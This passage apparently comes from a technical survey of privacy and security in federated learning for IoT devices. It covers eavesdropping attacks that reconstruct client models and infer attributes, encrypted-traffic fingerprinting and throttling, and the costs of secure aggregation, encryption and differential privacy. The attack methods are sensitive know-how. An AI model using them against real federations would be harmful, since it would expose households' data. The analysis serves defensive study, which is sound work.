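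A linear model that forecasts a reading from the previous 48 has 49 weights, including the bias, so an eavesdropper needs to observe 50 exchanges. A gateway that trains in every round completes them in 50 rounds. If each round instead selects 100 of 10,000 meters at random, a given meter would need about 5,000 rounds.

The attack also requires conditions that a sensor may not meet. The client has to hold at least d independent records and train on the same data each time. If a meter adds new readings every day, its best local model keeps changing, and the exchanges no longer fit a single equation. The global models must also differ enough for the attacker to solve for the unknowns, and they differ less as training converges. An eavesdropper would therefore learn the most in the early rounds.

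Random batches make the result approximate, with an error bound that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of messages, so halving it takes four times as many messages. In a follow-up paper, *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2025) tested this with two clients and a linear model with 11 weights, using only 12 intercepted exchanges. The reconstructed model got closer to the true one as the batch size rose from 64 to 1,024. Large batches usually protect a client from gradient inversion, but here they help the attacker by making the client's behaviour more predictable.

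Two earlier papers show that an eavesdropper can reconstruct clients' local models. Pan, He and Xu (2021), in *Local Model Privacy-Preserving Study for Federated Learning*, found that in linear regression an eavesdropper can decode each client's exact local model within a constant number of rounds. *What else is leaked when eavesdropping Federated Learning?* (2021) gives a reconstruction guarantee for linear models with any number of local steps, and a heuristic for other models. The heuristic reconstructed logistic regression models well, especially when the clients' data were very different, as household data usually are. According to the paper, the reconstructed model also makes membership and attribute inference more successful.

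### How far the attack extends to neural networks

Driouich and colleagues also propose a heuristic that works on any model. The attacker trains a second network to predict how the client will change a model it receives, then searches for a model at which the predicted change is close to zero. They tested it with ten clients and a three-layer fully connected network, and the attacker listened to 100 of 1,000 rounds.

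The table compares attacks on the reconstructed model with the best earlier ones, which use the client's updates or returned models directly.

| Data | Attack | Best earlier attack | Attack on the reconstructed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight prices | Attribute inference (journey type) | 73.1% | 77.8% |
| Census records | Attribute inference (gender) | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Synthetic records | Attribute inference | 66.3% | 71.1% |
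| Flight prices | Source inference | 82.1% | 84.3% |
| Census records | Source inference | 77.6% | 79.4% |
| Faces | Source inference | 58.9% | 63.8% |
| Faces | Image reconstruction (SSIM) | 0.26 | 0.34 |

The gains are consistent but small. The gender result looks even weaker because about two thirds of the people in this census dataset are men. Always guessing "male" would be right about 67% of the time, almost as good as the earlier attack and only six percentage points worse than the new one.

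The attack's main advantage is that it stays effective when clients have a lot of data. As the number of records per client grew, the earlier attribute attack fell from 76% to 62% on flight prices and from 77% to 61% on the census records, while the new attack stayed stable. Larger batches and more local passes didn't weaken its image reconstructions, and going from 10 clients to 100 made little difference to most of the attacks.

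The follow-up paper gives a reason to be cautious about the heuristic. For neural networks, its passive attacker doesn't reconstruct anything and uses the last model that the client sent back. Diana and colleagues expect that better techniques exist and leave them to future work. Four of them also worked on the earlier paper, so they would presumably have used its heuristic if it had been reliable. A network with thousands of weights also gives the attacker far more to learn than 100 examples can reveal.

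Even the last returned model was useful on regression tasks, where the model predicts a number. The attacker knows the rest of a record and its target, tries both values of the missing attribute, and keeps the one with the smaller error. Suppose a model predicts a home's scaled daily consumption and adds 0.5 if the home has electric heating. If it predicts 0.3 without heating and 0.8 with it, and the true value is 0.78, the home probably has electric heating. Diana and colleagues prove that for a linear model and a yes-or-no attribute the accuracy is at least

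1 − 4E / θ²

where E is the model's mean squared error on the client's data and θ is the weight of the attribute. With E = 0.01 and θ = 0.5, the attacker is right for at least 84% of the records. If E is 0.0625 or more, the bound guarantees nothing.

In Diana and colleagues' tests on neural networks, an eavesdropper inferred gender from income data in Louisiana with 75.3% accuracy, against 60.4% for a gradient-matching attack. On medical charges, it identified smokers with 95.9% accuracy, against 87.3%. On a larger income dataset with 51 clients, both attacks were close to guessing (55.8% and 55.0%). The eavesdropper's attack also did better when the clients' data were more uneven, but Diana and colleagues point out that their way of splitting the data strengthened the link between gender and income, which helps any attack of this kind.

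An attacker who can alter the traffic does much better. It isolates the client, as Nasr and colleagues did, by returning the client's own model with slight adjustments, and the client gradually trains its local model. After 50 extra rounds, accuracy rose to 94.3% in Louisiana and 78.1% on the larger income dataset. Diana and colleagues treat the server as the attacker, but a gateway that decrypts the traffic could do the same. An interceptor on an unprotected link could too, because without TLS, DTLS or OSCORE the client cannot tell who sent the model.

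### Full weights or weight changes

The form of an update affects how much an eavesdropper can learn from intercepting only some of the messages. In *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks*, Maity and Chakrabarti (2025) consider an attacker that intercepts only the uplink, the messages from one client to the server, and tries to estimate the client's current model. They measure protection as the expected squared distance between the client's model and the attacker's estimate.

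A client that sends its full weights has no protection against eavesdropping, because a single intercepted message gives the attacker the model, and an attacker with any chance of intercepting a message will eventually succeed. FedAvg, as McMahan and colleagues described it, sends full weights. Other algorithms, such as SCAFFOLD, send only weight changes, which leaves some protection even if the attacker intercepts every message.

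An attacker who knows the starting model and adds up one client's changes doesn't recover that client's model, because the client starts each round from the new global model rather than its own last one. Suppose the global weight is 2.0 and a client sends a change of −0.4, ending at 1.6. The server averages the updates of all clients, and the next global weight is 1.96. The client starts from there, sends a change of −0.3 and ends at 1.66. The attacker would calculate 2.0 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.3. This sum omits the jump from 1.6 to 1.96, which depends on what the other clients sent, and it will omit similar jumps in later rounds.

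Maity and Chakrabarti tested this with eight clients training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 30 rounds while an attacker intercepted half of the messages. The client's model reached 55 to 63% accuracy. The attacker's estimate of it reached about 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes, or 20 to 30% if the attacker started from the client's first model. Intercepting every message raised the estimate's final accuracy only from about 12% to 13%.

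This attacker always estimates the missing jumps as zero, and Maity and Chakrabarti leave better estimates to future work. An attacker that listened to several clients could average their changes to approximate the jumps, much as the server does.

Sending weight changes instead of full weights doesn't protect the data either. In a second experiment, Maity and Chakrabarti compared weight changes without noise to full weights with extremely weak differential privacy (ε = 100). The attacker reconstructed more detailed images from the weight changes. The paper nevertheless concludes that weight changes protect better, because the attacker's estimated model classified its reconstructed images correctly less than 1% of the time, compared with 13 to 38% for the intercepted noisy model. This is a strange measure of protection, since random guessing should score about 10%, and a stolen model's accuracy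 on blurred images is weak evidence of what someone could learn from them. The division that recovers a single record also works on weight changes, and it doesn't require the model.

### What the downlink adds

The downlink carries the global model to the clients, so an attacker who hears it gets the jumps that the uplink leaves out. Maity and Chakrabarti define a weight change as the difference between the client's new model and the global model it received. They don't consider this case, but it follows from their definition that an attacker can recover the client's model from one matching pair of messages by adding the change to the global weight. In the example, the attacker hears the global weight of 1.96 and the change of −0.3, and knows that the client's model is now 1.66.

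| What the outsider can read | Client sends full weights | Client sends weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Uplink only | The client's model after each round | The update, but only a rough estimate of the model |
| Downlink only | The global model | The global model |
| Both directions | The client's model and update and, after enough rounds, possibly its local model | The same |

The downlink is often easier to intercept than the uplink. A gateway on mains power may transmit more strongly than a battery-powered sensor, and the server sends the same model to every client in the cohort, so an attacker can intercept it on the way to any of them. The attacker may also be able to get the global model without eavesdropping, by buying a device, enrolling it and reading the model from its memory. The protection from sending weight changes therefore depends on keeping the global model secret, even though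 thousands of devices hold it. This protection works best in a closed network, such as a factory where outsiders can't enrol a device.

### Sending only part of an update

An eavesdropper also learns less when clients send less. *Decentralized Federated Learning by Partial Message Exchange* (Sha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training without a server, in which each device sends its neighbours a random selection of its weights. The receiver averages the weights that arrive and uses its own values for the missing ones. The paper also analyses the risk that a passive attacker who sees this partial traffic for a limited number of rounds can reconstruct data.

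An attacker can piece together most of a model from a series of partial messages. If each message contains a random 10% of the weights, an attacker who intercepts 20 messages sees 88% of the weights at least once, and one who intercepts 44 sees 99%. Some values will be out of date, but the weights change little towards the end of training, so old values are then almost as good as new ones. The number of rounds an attacker can listen for therefore matters at least as much as the share of weights in each message. Sha and colleagues also have devices choose their neighbours at random, which slows down an attacker who can hear only one link.

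If clients sent random parts of their weight changes instead, a single message could still reveal data. To recover a reading from a fully connected first layer, an attacker needs the change in one of that reading's weights and the change in the same neuron's bias. If a message contains a random 10% of the values, it has a 1% chance of including both for a given neuron. If 32 neurons responded to a single record, the attacker has 32 chances to recover each reading and recovers about 27% of them. The same calculation applies to an eavesdropper who receives only part of a complete update because of poor reception.

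### When the updates add up in the air

Over-the-air aggregation uses the radio channel to add the updates. All clients transmit at the same moment on the same frequency, each with a signal strength proportional to the value it sends. Radio waves add up, so the receiver measures the sum directly. Sending 100 updates then takes about as long as sending one, which is useful on a slow link.

Signals weaken by different amounts on the way to the server, so each client first corrects for its own loss. Suppose client A has the value 5 and loses half its signal strength, while client B has the value 9 and loses none. A transmits 10, B transmits 9, and the server receives 5 + 9 = 14, plus some noise. As in secure aggregation, the server doesn't see the individual values, but here that privacy depends on the physics of the channel instead of a cryptographic proof.

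An eavesdropper somewhere else receives the two signals in different proportions. If it stands near A and receives 90% of A's signal strength but only 20% of B's, it measures 0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 10.8, of which 9 comes from A. The closer it gets to one device, the less the others hide that device's update. The clients can't encrypt their signals with a standard method, because adding two encrypted values does not give the encryption of their sum.

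The clients could add masks that cancel at the server. If A sends 5 + m and B sends 9 − m, corrected for losses as before, the server still receives 14. The masks reach the eavesdropper at unequal strengths, so they don't cancel there. It receives 10.8 + 1.6m and learns little if m is large and random. The masks cancel at the server only if the clients estimate their losses accurately and synchronize their transmissions. Zaman and colleagues give aggregation over noisy, fading channels as one reason IoT designers have to plan privacy protections together with the network.

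### What encrypted traffic still shows

Encryption hides what a message contains but not how long it is. An update from the small forecasting network in the earlier examples fits in fewer than 50 Wi-Fi packets, while one from ResNet-18 is about 45 megabytes and needs about 30,000.

In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider can use such differences to identify the kind of model a client trains. They believe theirs is the first study to do so for federated learning from encrypted wireless traffic. Their attacker sits at the Wi-Fi access point through which clients reach the server, and could be a hacked router, a listener on the radio link or a curious operator. It can't decrypt, change or block anything, but it sees the size, direction and time of every packet and the hardware (MAC) address of the device that sent or received it.

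The attack tries to tell two families of model apart, convolutional and recurrent networks. It works like this:

1. The attacker records traffic at the access point and uses the MAC addresses to separate the clients.
2. It cuts each client's traffic into windows of 250 to 300 seconds, because it may have started listening at any point in the training.
3. It computes flow features for each window, which summarise the whole window. They include the average, spread and extremes of the number of packets per second, and statistics on packet size in each direction.
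4. It also computes packet features, which preserve more detail. These are a histogram of packet lengths, and the size and timing of the first and last packets.
5. One random forest estimates the model family from the flow features and another from the packet features.
6. A final classifier combines the two estimates.

The attacker has to train these classifiers on labelled traffic from its own experiments. Shuvo and colleagues built a test network with a desktop server and three clients: an Nvidia Jetson Orin (a small computer with a graphics processor), a Windows laptop and a MacBook. They trained convolutional networks, including ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet, on image datasets, and recurrent networks, including several GRU and LSTM models, on smartphone motion data, heart recordings and sunspot counts. They used non-IID data and three aggregation methods.

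The attacker had seen all the model types during training in the closed-world test, but only some of them in the open-world test. Each cell of the table gives two F1 scores, the first with logistic regression as the final classifier and the second with boosted decision trees.

| Test | Family to detect | Flow features only | Packet features only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world | Convolutional | 96.3% / 97.1% | 89.4% / 87.6% | 99.2% / 99.2% |
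| Closed world | Recurrent | 94.5% / 94.6% | 76.6% / 68.8% | 98.0% / 98.0% |
| Open world | Convolutional | 80.0% / 92.9% | 58.7% / 51.0% | 91.4% / 90.9% |
| Open world | Recurrent | 89.3% / 91.7% | 71.8% / 55.4% | 88.0% / 87.9% |

In the table, combining the features beat using the flow features alone in only one of the four open-world comparisons, which doesn't support Shuvo and colleagues' claim of a consistent advantage. The combination did make the scores steadier, with standard deviations of 5 to 10 points, compared with 7 to 25 for the flow features alone. Given this spread, most of the open-world differences are too small to mean much. Either way, an attacker with simple summaries of traffic can usually tell the two families apart.

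In the open-world setting, the combined classifier found all the convolutional traffic, but about 15% of what it labeled convolutional was something else. Everything it labeled recurrent was recurrent, but it missed about a fifth of the recurrent traffic.

F1 scores generally rose as the window grew from 60 to 240 seconds, then stayed about the same until 420 seconds. Longer windows included idle periods and several rounds of training, which blurred the patterns, though scores remained close to 80% up to 600 seconds.

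### Slowing down a client

Shuvo and colleagues then tested what an attacker could do with this knowledge. They limited clients' bandwidth to a third of what the model normally uses and measured how much longer the global model took to reach 90% accuracy. They slowed down only one client in synchronous training, because the server waits for every client, but several in asynchronous training, because the server uses each update as it arrives.

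| Model | What the attacker believed | Extra time, one client (synchronous) | Extra time, several clients (asynchronous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Convolutional | 109% | 319% |
| Recurrent | Recurrent | 20% | 19% |
| Convolutional | Recurrent | 0.1% | 40% |

The attacker had to identify the model correctly to do much damage to convolutional training. The convolutional models used 216 megabits per second on average and the recurrent ones 384, so an attacker who mistakes a convolutional model for a recurrent one probably sets the bandwidth limit too high. Mistaking a recurrent model for a convolutional one caused a longer delay than a correct guess, but took about 167% more effort, measured as the number of clients under attack multiplied by the ratio of normal to reduced bandwidth.

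This attacker has to control the access point, whereas the attacker in the first experiment only listened. With that control, this attacker could block all of the client's traffic without knowing anything about the model. Identifying the model mainly helps it cause a long delay that still looks like a bad connection.

### Is the model family worth hiding?

All clients in a federation normally train the same kind of model, so every participant knows the model family. Shuvo and colleagues argue that knowing the family helps an attacker choose suitable inversion or membership attacks. However, an outsider who can't decrypt the updates can't run most of those attacks. The family also hints at the type of data, because convolutional networks often handle images and recurrent networks often handle sequential data, but it doesn't reveal what the data contain.

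The experiment can't show whether the attacker recognised the architecture itself or only differences that went with it, such as large versus small updates or images versus short series. Every recurrent model trained on sequences, and the convolutional models trained on images. The classifier might therefore mistake a small convolutional network that forecasts electricity use for a recurrent one. Models in the same family, such as ResNet and DenseNet, were hard to tell apart by their traffic.

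The three clients are also far more powerful than most IoT devices, and their Wi-Fi is much faster than the connections most of those devices use. On a slow long-range radio link, a single update can take more than ten minutes, so it would fill two whole windows with an almost constant stream of packets. The statistical patterns would probably disappear, but the attacker could count the bytes instead. If the client doesn't compress its update, dividing the total by four, the usual number of bytes per weight, gives roughly the number of weights.

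Shuvo and colleagues assume that devices keep the same MAC address. Many phones change theirs to avoid tracking, but meters and appliances often don't, so this assumption is more realistic for the IoT than for phones. They also assume that each client trains only one model at a time, but a gateway with a separate model for each type of device, as in DÏoT, would violate this. An eavesdropper might instead be able to estimate roughly how many types of device the home contains from the number of models the gateway downloads.

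The most sensitive information for a household may be that its device takes part at all, as in the earlier example of a model trained on patients with one disease. An attacker at the router can learn this from the server's internet address, without a classifier.

The time between receiving a model and sending an update can also reveal how much data a device trained on, since training takes longer on more records. Shuvo and colleagues cite earlier work in which training times revealed the size of a dataset. Suppose a gateway trains an intrusion detector on the packets collected since the last round, making five passes at 1,000 packets a second. A 60-second pause suggests about 12,000 packets, and a 10-second pause about 2,000. A router can count packets directly, but someone who only taps the line to the server could use the pauses to tell when the home was quiet. No one seems to have tested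 this on an IoT federation.

Compression can have a similar effect. If a client sends only the changes above a fixed threshold, an unusual day produces a longer message than an ordinary one, and an eavesdropper can see the length despite the encryption. Sending a fixed number of values in every round avoids this.

Shuvo and colleagues discuss, but didn't test, countermeasures that include padding messages, randomising when clients send them and changing MAC addresses. They also list secure aggregation, but this wouldn't hide the architecture from an outsider, because a masked update is as long as the original. Clients would have to pad their messages to a common length to hide the model's size, and send them at fixed times to hide how long they trained. TLS 1.3 lets senders add padding, but someone has to configure it, and every added byte uses airtime and battery power.

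## What the protections cost on small devices and how they interfere with one another

Padding makes a sensor's messages longer, and most stronger protections burden the sensor more. Secure aggregation and homomorphic encryption mainly add traffic. Differential privacy adds computation or lowers the model's accuracy, depending on who adds the noise and when. Some protections also fail when combined, because one removes information that another needs.

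### Masks, keys and missing devices

The overhead of the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues comes from the extra messages it requires, since masking hardly lengthens an update. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system for phones, reports four rounds of messages for each round of training. Devices have to stay reachable until the last round of messages, when the server collects the secrets that remove the masks. If too few devices answer, the aggregation fails.

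Clients also need new masks every round. If client A in the earlier example reused its mask of 73 and sent 78 in one round and 80 in the next, the server would learn that A's value had risen by 2. *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning* (2024) gives this as the reason traditional protocols renegotiate masks every round. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), each client generates two new key pairs per round but shares masks only with some neighbours, which saves work in a large cohort.

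The more colluding clients the protocol has to withstand, the fewer devices can drop out. According to *LightSecAgg*, a cohort of N clients can lose D of them and still protect the rest against T colluders only if N − D > T. With 100 sensors, a round can lose up to 49 if T = 50, but only 33 if T = 66. If 40 sensors drop out in the second case, the round fails and the energy the other 60 used is wasted.

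### A one-shot protocol on a Raspberry Pi

Emmaka and Tran (2025), in *One-Shot Secure Aggregation*, propose a protocol for the IoT, Hyb-Agg, in which each client sends a single message per round. It works like this:

1. In a one-time setup, all clients exchange public keys through the server.
2. In each round, a client encrypts its update with a scheme that lets the server add encrypted numbers. It also computes a decryption share, the number that would undo its own encryption.
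3. It hides the decryption share under masks that it has in common with every other client, and sends both parts.
4. The server adds up all the encrypted updates and all the masked shares. The masks cancel, and the two totals together give the sum of the updates.

On a Raspberry Pi 4, with 50 clients and 8,192 values per update, a client needed 0.43 seconds and the server 0.19 seconds. The upload was 787 kilobytes. Emmaka and Tran describe this as a twelvefold expansion, but they count eight bytes for each original value, while most models use four or fewer. The table compares the protocol with an unprotected update at four bytes per value, sent over a ten-kilobit-per-second link.

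| Update | Values | Unprotected | Hyb-Agg | Sending time, unprotected | Sending time, Hyb-Agg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the Raspberry Pi | 8,192 | 33 KB | 787 KB | 26 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Small forecasting network | 16,608 | 66 KB | About 3.1 MB | 53 seconds | 42 minutes |
| Larger test on a laptop | 65,536 | 262 KB | 6.3 MB | 3.5 minutes | 84 minutes |

The middle row is an estimate. The encryption packs values into blocks, and each block size holds twice as many values as the next smaller one. The forecasting network has 224 more weights than fit in a block of 16,384 values, so removing 224 weights would halve the upload.

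Emmaka and Tran didn't measure energy, and there seems to be no published figure for the energy secure aggregation uses on a battery-powered sensor. As a rough guide, suppose a radio draws 100 milliwatts while sending and the battery holds 30 kilojoules, about as much as a lithium AA cell. Ignoring the sensor's other energy use, sending one unprotected update a day from the forecasting network would drain the battery in 15 years. With Hyb-Agg, daily updates would drain it in four months.

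The timings are also more favorable than a real network would produce. One Raspberry Pi simulated all 50 clients and the server, using random numbers as updates, with no radio link and no dropouts. A Pi 4 with eight gigabytes of memory is closer to a gateway than to a sensor, and a microcontroller with 256 kilobytes couldn't hold the whole upload at once. As tested, the protocol also needs every client to respond, because one missing client leaves uncancelled masks in the sum. If each of 50 sensors independently misses 2% of rounds, all 50 respond in only 36% of rounds. Emmaka and Tran suggest adding secret sharing, as Bonawitz and colleagues did, but acknowledge that this would require more communication.

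The encryption seems to add no protection. Under the protocol's own equations, the server can cancel it, apart from a little noise, by adding the two parts of a single client's message. This leaves the update plus the client's mask, which is exactly what ordinary masking sends. With the earlier numbers, the server would see 78 either way. A client that sent only the masked update would therefore have the same protection while sending about 33 kilobytes instead of 787. The equations for the masks also contain no round number, so an implementation that followed them literally would reuse the masks and reveal how each client's update changes between rounds.

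### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up encrypted updates without decrypting them. The overhead depends on the scheme and the hardware. In *FedHENet* (2026), encryption made the payload 2.25 times larger, took 840 milliseconds per client and increased total computing time by less than 5%. In *FedBit* (2025), encryption took 52% of a client's round on an ordinary processor when the model classified CIFAR-10 images, but only 7% with a smaller dataset. Special hardware cut both shares to below 5%.

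A hybrid design can shrink the upload. The client encrypts its update with an ordinary cipher, which barely lengthens it, and the server converts the result into homomorphic form. *Federated Learning* (2025) tested such a design and found that uploads were over 2,000 times larger with purely homomorphic encryption. The hybrid lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 97.6% and made the server much slower. It also doesn't shrink the download. In *A Privacy-Centric Approach* (2025), each client uploaded 1.05 megabytes per round and downloaded 16.8, which would take almost four hours at ten kilobits per second.

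Most of these figures come from laptops and servers, but *HHEML* (2025) used a small development board with a programmable chip. Encryption on the client took 356 milliseconds in software and 6.5 milliseconds on the chip, although the task was classifying encrypted inputs, not training a model.

The simplest homomorphic schemes are also risky on unattended devices, because all clients encrypt under one key and share the secret that decrypts the result. An attacker who extracts that secret from one meter can decrypt everyone's updates if they can also read the encrypted traffic, as the server can.

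### The computing time of differential privacy

Zaman and colleagues describe noise-based methods as light on computation and well suited to embedded devices, which is true if the client clips its finished update and adds noise once per round. It is less true of DP-SGD, the usual method for protecting single records, which clips and adds noise during training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes the client computing a separate gradient for each record, clipping each one to a length C, summing them with noise of standard deviation σC, and dividing by the batch size.

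*How to DP-fy ML* (2023) puts the slowdown from DP-SGD at about 1.5 times with an efficient method, but two studies of federated training measured larger slowdowns. DP-SGD took 3.4 times as long per round in *Feature Suppression and Differential Privacy for Residential Traffic Classification* (2026). In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), it took 4.1 times as long, increasing training time from 486 to 2,012 seconds. In *Privacy-Preserving Blockchain-Based Federated Learning for IoT Devices* (2019), a Raspberry Pi 4 needed 96 minutes for forty passes over 6,000 images. If that training took 3.4 to 4.1 times as long, it would last about five and a half to six and a half hours.

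Clipping each window's gradient separately may slow a microcontroller less than a larger computer. Most of the slowdown comes from giving up batch processing, and a device with little memory already handles one window at a time. It would only have to clip each gradient before adding it to the total.

### Why small federations need more noise

If the server clips every update to length c and adds noise once, the noise in the average of n clients' updates has a standard deviation of σc/n per weight. With σ = 1, that is 0.05c for 20 clients and 0.0001c for 10,000, so the smaller federation gets 500 times as much noise. If each device adds its own noise instead, the standard deviation is σc/√n, which is why the noise was ten times larger in the earlier example with 100 devices.

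These numbers are small for a single weight, but the noise across all d weights adds up to a vector about √d times as long as the noise in one weight, while clipping limits the average update to a length of at most c.

| Clients and source of noise (σ = 1) | Noise per weight | Total length, 16,608 weights | Total length, 49 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, server | 0.05c | 6.4c | 0.35c |
| 100, server | 0.01c | 1.3c | 0.07c |
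| 10,000, server | 0.0001c | 0.013c | 0.0007c |
| 100, each device | 0.1c | 12.9c | 0.7c |

With 20 gateways and the small forecasting network, the noise vector is at least six times as long as the update it hides. The model can still learn, because noise partly cancels over many rounds while a consistent signal adds up, but it learns slowly. The noise does much less harm to a linear model with 49 weights, which is another reason to prefer one on a meter.

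More rounds also use up more of the privacy budget. By the simplest count, T rounds at ε each use Tε in total (*DataGuard*, 2026), so 50 rounds at 0.1 use 5. Finer accounting gives a lower total, and random sampling lowers it further, because an observer doesn't know whose data a round used. A factory where all 20 gateways train in every round gets no benefit from sampling at the level of whole clients.

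Developers of larger systems use more clients per round when they add differential privacy. The experiments listed in *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2023) used 8 to 64 clients per round without differential privacy and 256 to 1,024 with it. An operator with 20 gateways has too few clients to do this.

### Accuracy and attacks at stated budgets

There is little evidence from IoT data. The clearest comes from tests by Tusar and Sazid, in which noise barely lowered the accuracy of intrusion detectors, even at ε = 0.3. But intrusion detection is an easy task on which many models exceed 95% accuracy, so a forecasting model might lose more.

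*Feature Suppression and Differential Privacy for Residential Traffic Classification* compared DP-SGD with leaving out some of the input features, in a federation of two homes. Membership inference had little success overall, and its AUC showed no clear difference between feature suppression and either DP-SGD or ordinary training. The noise in DP-SGD still has a purpose because, as the paper points out, only DP-SGD comes with a guarantee against attacks nobody has tried. With two homes, that guarantee can realistically cover only single records, because hiding a whole home would take noise of σc/2 on every weight.

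Soomro and colleagues compare their detector with one that Ruzafa-Alcázar and colleagues designed for the industrial IoT, which uses differential privacy. Their chart shows accuracies on N-BaIoT of about 99.5% for their own detector and 93% for the other. This is weak evidence of how much the noise reduces accuracy, because they drew synthetic curves from final accuracies that others had reported, and the chart doesn't give the privacy parameter ε.

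### Masks hide the outliers

Robust aggregation requires the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In the earlier example, five clients sent 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12 and −5.9. With masking, the server learns only that the sum is −5.51. It can tell that something is wrong, but not which client to exclude. It can't enforce clipping either, because clients would have to clip their own updates before masking them, and a malicious client would skip that step.

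One compromise is to form small groups, aggregate securely within each group and screen the group sums for poisoning. Google's system has a suitable structure, since it runs secure aggregation separately on each intermediate aggregator and then combines the results without it. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the groups are random, about 67% of groups of ten contain an attacker, so the median of the group sums is no longer safe. With groups of five the share falls to 42%, which the median can tolerate, but a sum over five clients protects each of them much less.

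### Screening removes unusual households

Tests of SecureDyn-FL, a framework by Soomro and colleagues, show how badly screening can fail when honest clients hold different data. In one setting, 10 of the 20 clients held only harmless traffic and the other 10 held only malicious traffic. The table gives the detector's accuracy on N-BaIoT data.

| Method | No attack | Harmless traffic relabelled as malicious | Scaled updates | Identical poisoned updates |
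|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.9% | 98.6% | 46.4% | 46.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 97.5% | 46.4% | 46.0% | 72.5% |
| FLTrust | 98.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 98.6% |
| SecureDyn-FL | 98.4% | 96.0% | 98.2% | 99.0% |

When attackers relabelled harmless traffic, the trimmed mean and FLTrust ended up with an accuracy of about 46%, while the plain average was almost unaffected. A detector that labelled everything an attack would score about the same, since 47% of the dataset is malicious traffic. The trimmed mean probably failed because the attackers' updates resembled those of the honest clients that held only malicious traffic. Together, these two groups would have outnumbered the clients with harmless traffic, so the trimmed mean would have discarded the updates from that honest minority. FLTrust doesn't rely on a majority, so it must have failed for some other reason.

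SecureDyn-FL did best overall, although the plain average beat it in the first two columns. SecureDyn-FL's auditor measures how far each update lies from the centre of its cluster and flags large changes in that distance between rounds. A family that goes on holiday could trigger this check, while an attacker that poisons its updates in the same way from the first round would not.

### Noise gives attackers room

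ElZemity and Arief list differential privacy as a defence against both inference and poisoning. Against poisoning, only the clipping helps, and the noise can make things worse if the devices add it themselves.

Suppose 100 devices each limit their update to a length of c, then add noise with a standard deviation of c to all 16,608 weights. The noise makes each update about 129c long and puts any two about 182c apart. If an attacker adds a push of 50c to similar noise, its update is still only about 189c from the others, so a rule such as Krum, which compares these distances, could hardly detect it. The push moves the average by 0.5c, half the maximum length of the average of honest updates before noise.

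If the server clips the updates first and adds the noise afterwards, the same attacker can move the average by at most 0.01c per round. The noise doesn't hide the attack, but it doesn't stop it either. With σ = 1, the noise in the direction of the push has a standard deviation of 0.01c, equal to the largest push possible in one round. Over 100 rounds, the push grows a hundredfold, but the standard deviation of the noise grows only tenfold. This fits the result that clipping and noise failed to stop the backdoor in DÏoT, where the compromised devices took part repeatedly.

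Clipping updates on the server protects against poisoning, but the server has to see each update before masks or noise hide it, and devices that don't trust the server can't allow that.

### Whom the devices have to trust

*PRoVeFL* (2026) observes that schemes combining secure aggregation with screening often require a lot of computation and communication or rely on weaker trust assumptions. The schemes differ mostly in where they place that trust.

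SecureDyn-FL relies on a central auditor that registers the clients, hands out their keys and checks their updates. Soomro and colleagues state that the auditor learns nothing about the gradients. This claim is hard to reconcile with the checks, because measuring an update's distance from a cluster requires squaring, and the encryption supports only addition. Someone has to decrypt the updates first, and the auditor issued the keys. A utility that ran both the server and the auditor could read every update, as it could without encryption.

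In the privacy tests, encryption lowered the structural similarity between reconstructed and original inputs from 0.78 to 0.07, and membership inference fell from 82% to 51%. But the attacker in both tests was a server without the keys. Testing an attack on the combined global model, which the encryption doesn't protect, would be more informative.

Encryption also takes a lot of time and data for small devices. On a laptop, one encryption with a 2,048-bit key took 0.098 seconds, so encrypting the 16,608 weights of the forecasting network one at a time would take 27 minutes. Each encrypted value consists of two numbers of at least 2,048 bits, which brings the total to at least 8.5 megabytes. Rounding the weights to 8 bits first would not reduce this total, because the encrypted values stay the same length. Soomro and colleagues prune updates to reduce the load, and describe their framework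 as mainly suited to federations with few clients and sufficient computing resources.

Other designs divide trust between two parties. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026), the server and a second party, the initiator, each generate a random seed for every client, and neither can recover an update alone. It is reasonable to assume the two won't collude if a utility runs one part and a consumer organisation the other, but the division offers little protection if the second party is a contractor that the utility pays.

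*FORTA* (2025) describes a third approach, in which the server learns only the distances between protected updates and discards the outliers. A server that can enrol 50 fake clients can still recover any honest client's update to a linear model with 49 weights, because the update's distances from 50 known points determine it exactly. Trusted hardware on the clients avoids this problem, but cheap devices often don't have it.

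For most households, the practical choice is probably to have a mains-powered gateway handle the computation. A device like the Raspberry Pi can mask an update in under a second, and the sensors then need only an encrypted link to the gateway. Secure aggregation across many gateways hides each home's update from an honest-but-curious server. This arrangement requires complete trust in the gateway, and the server still can't be used to identify which gateway is sending poisoned updates.
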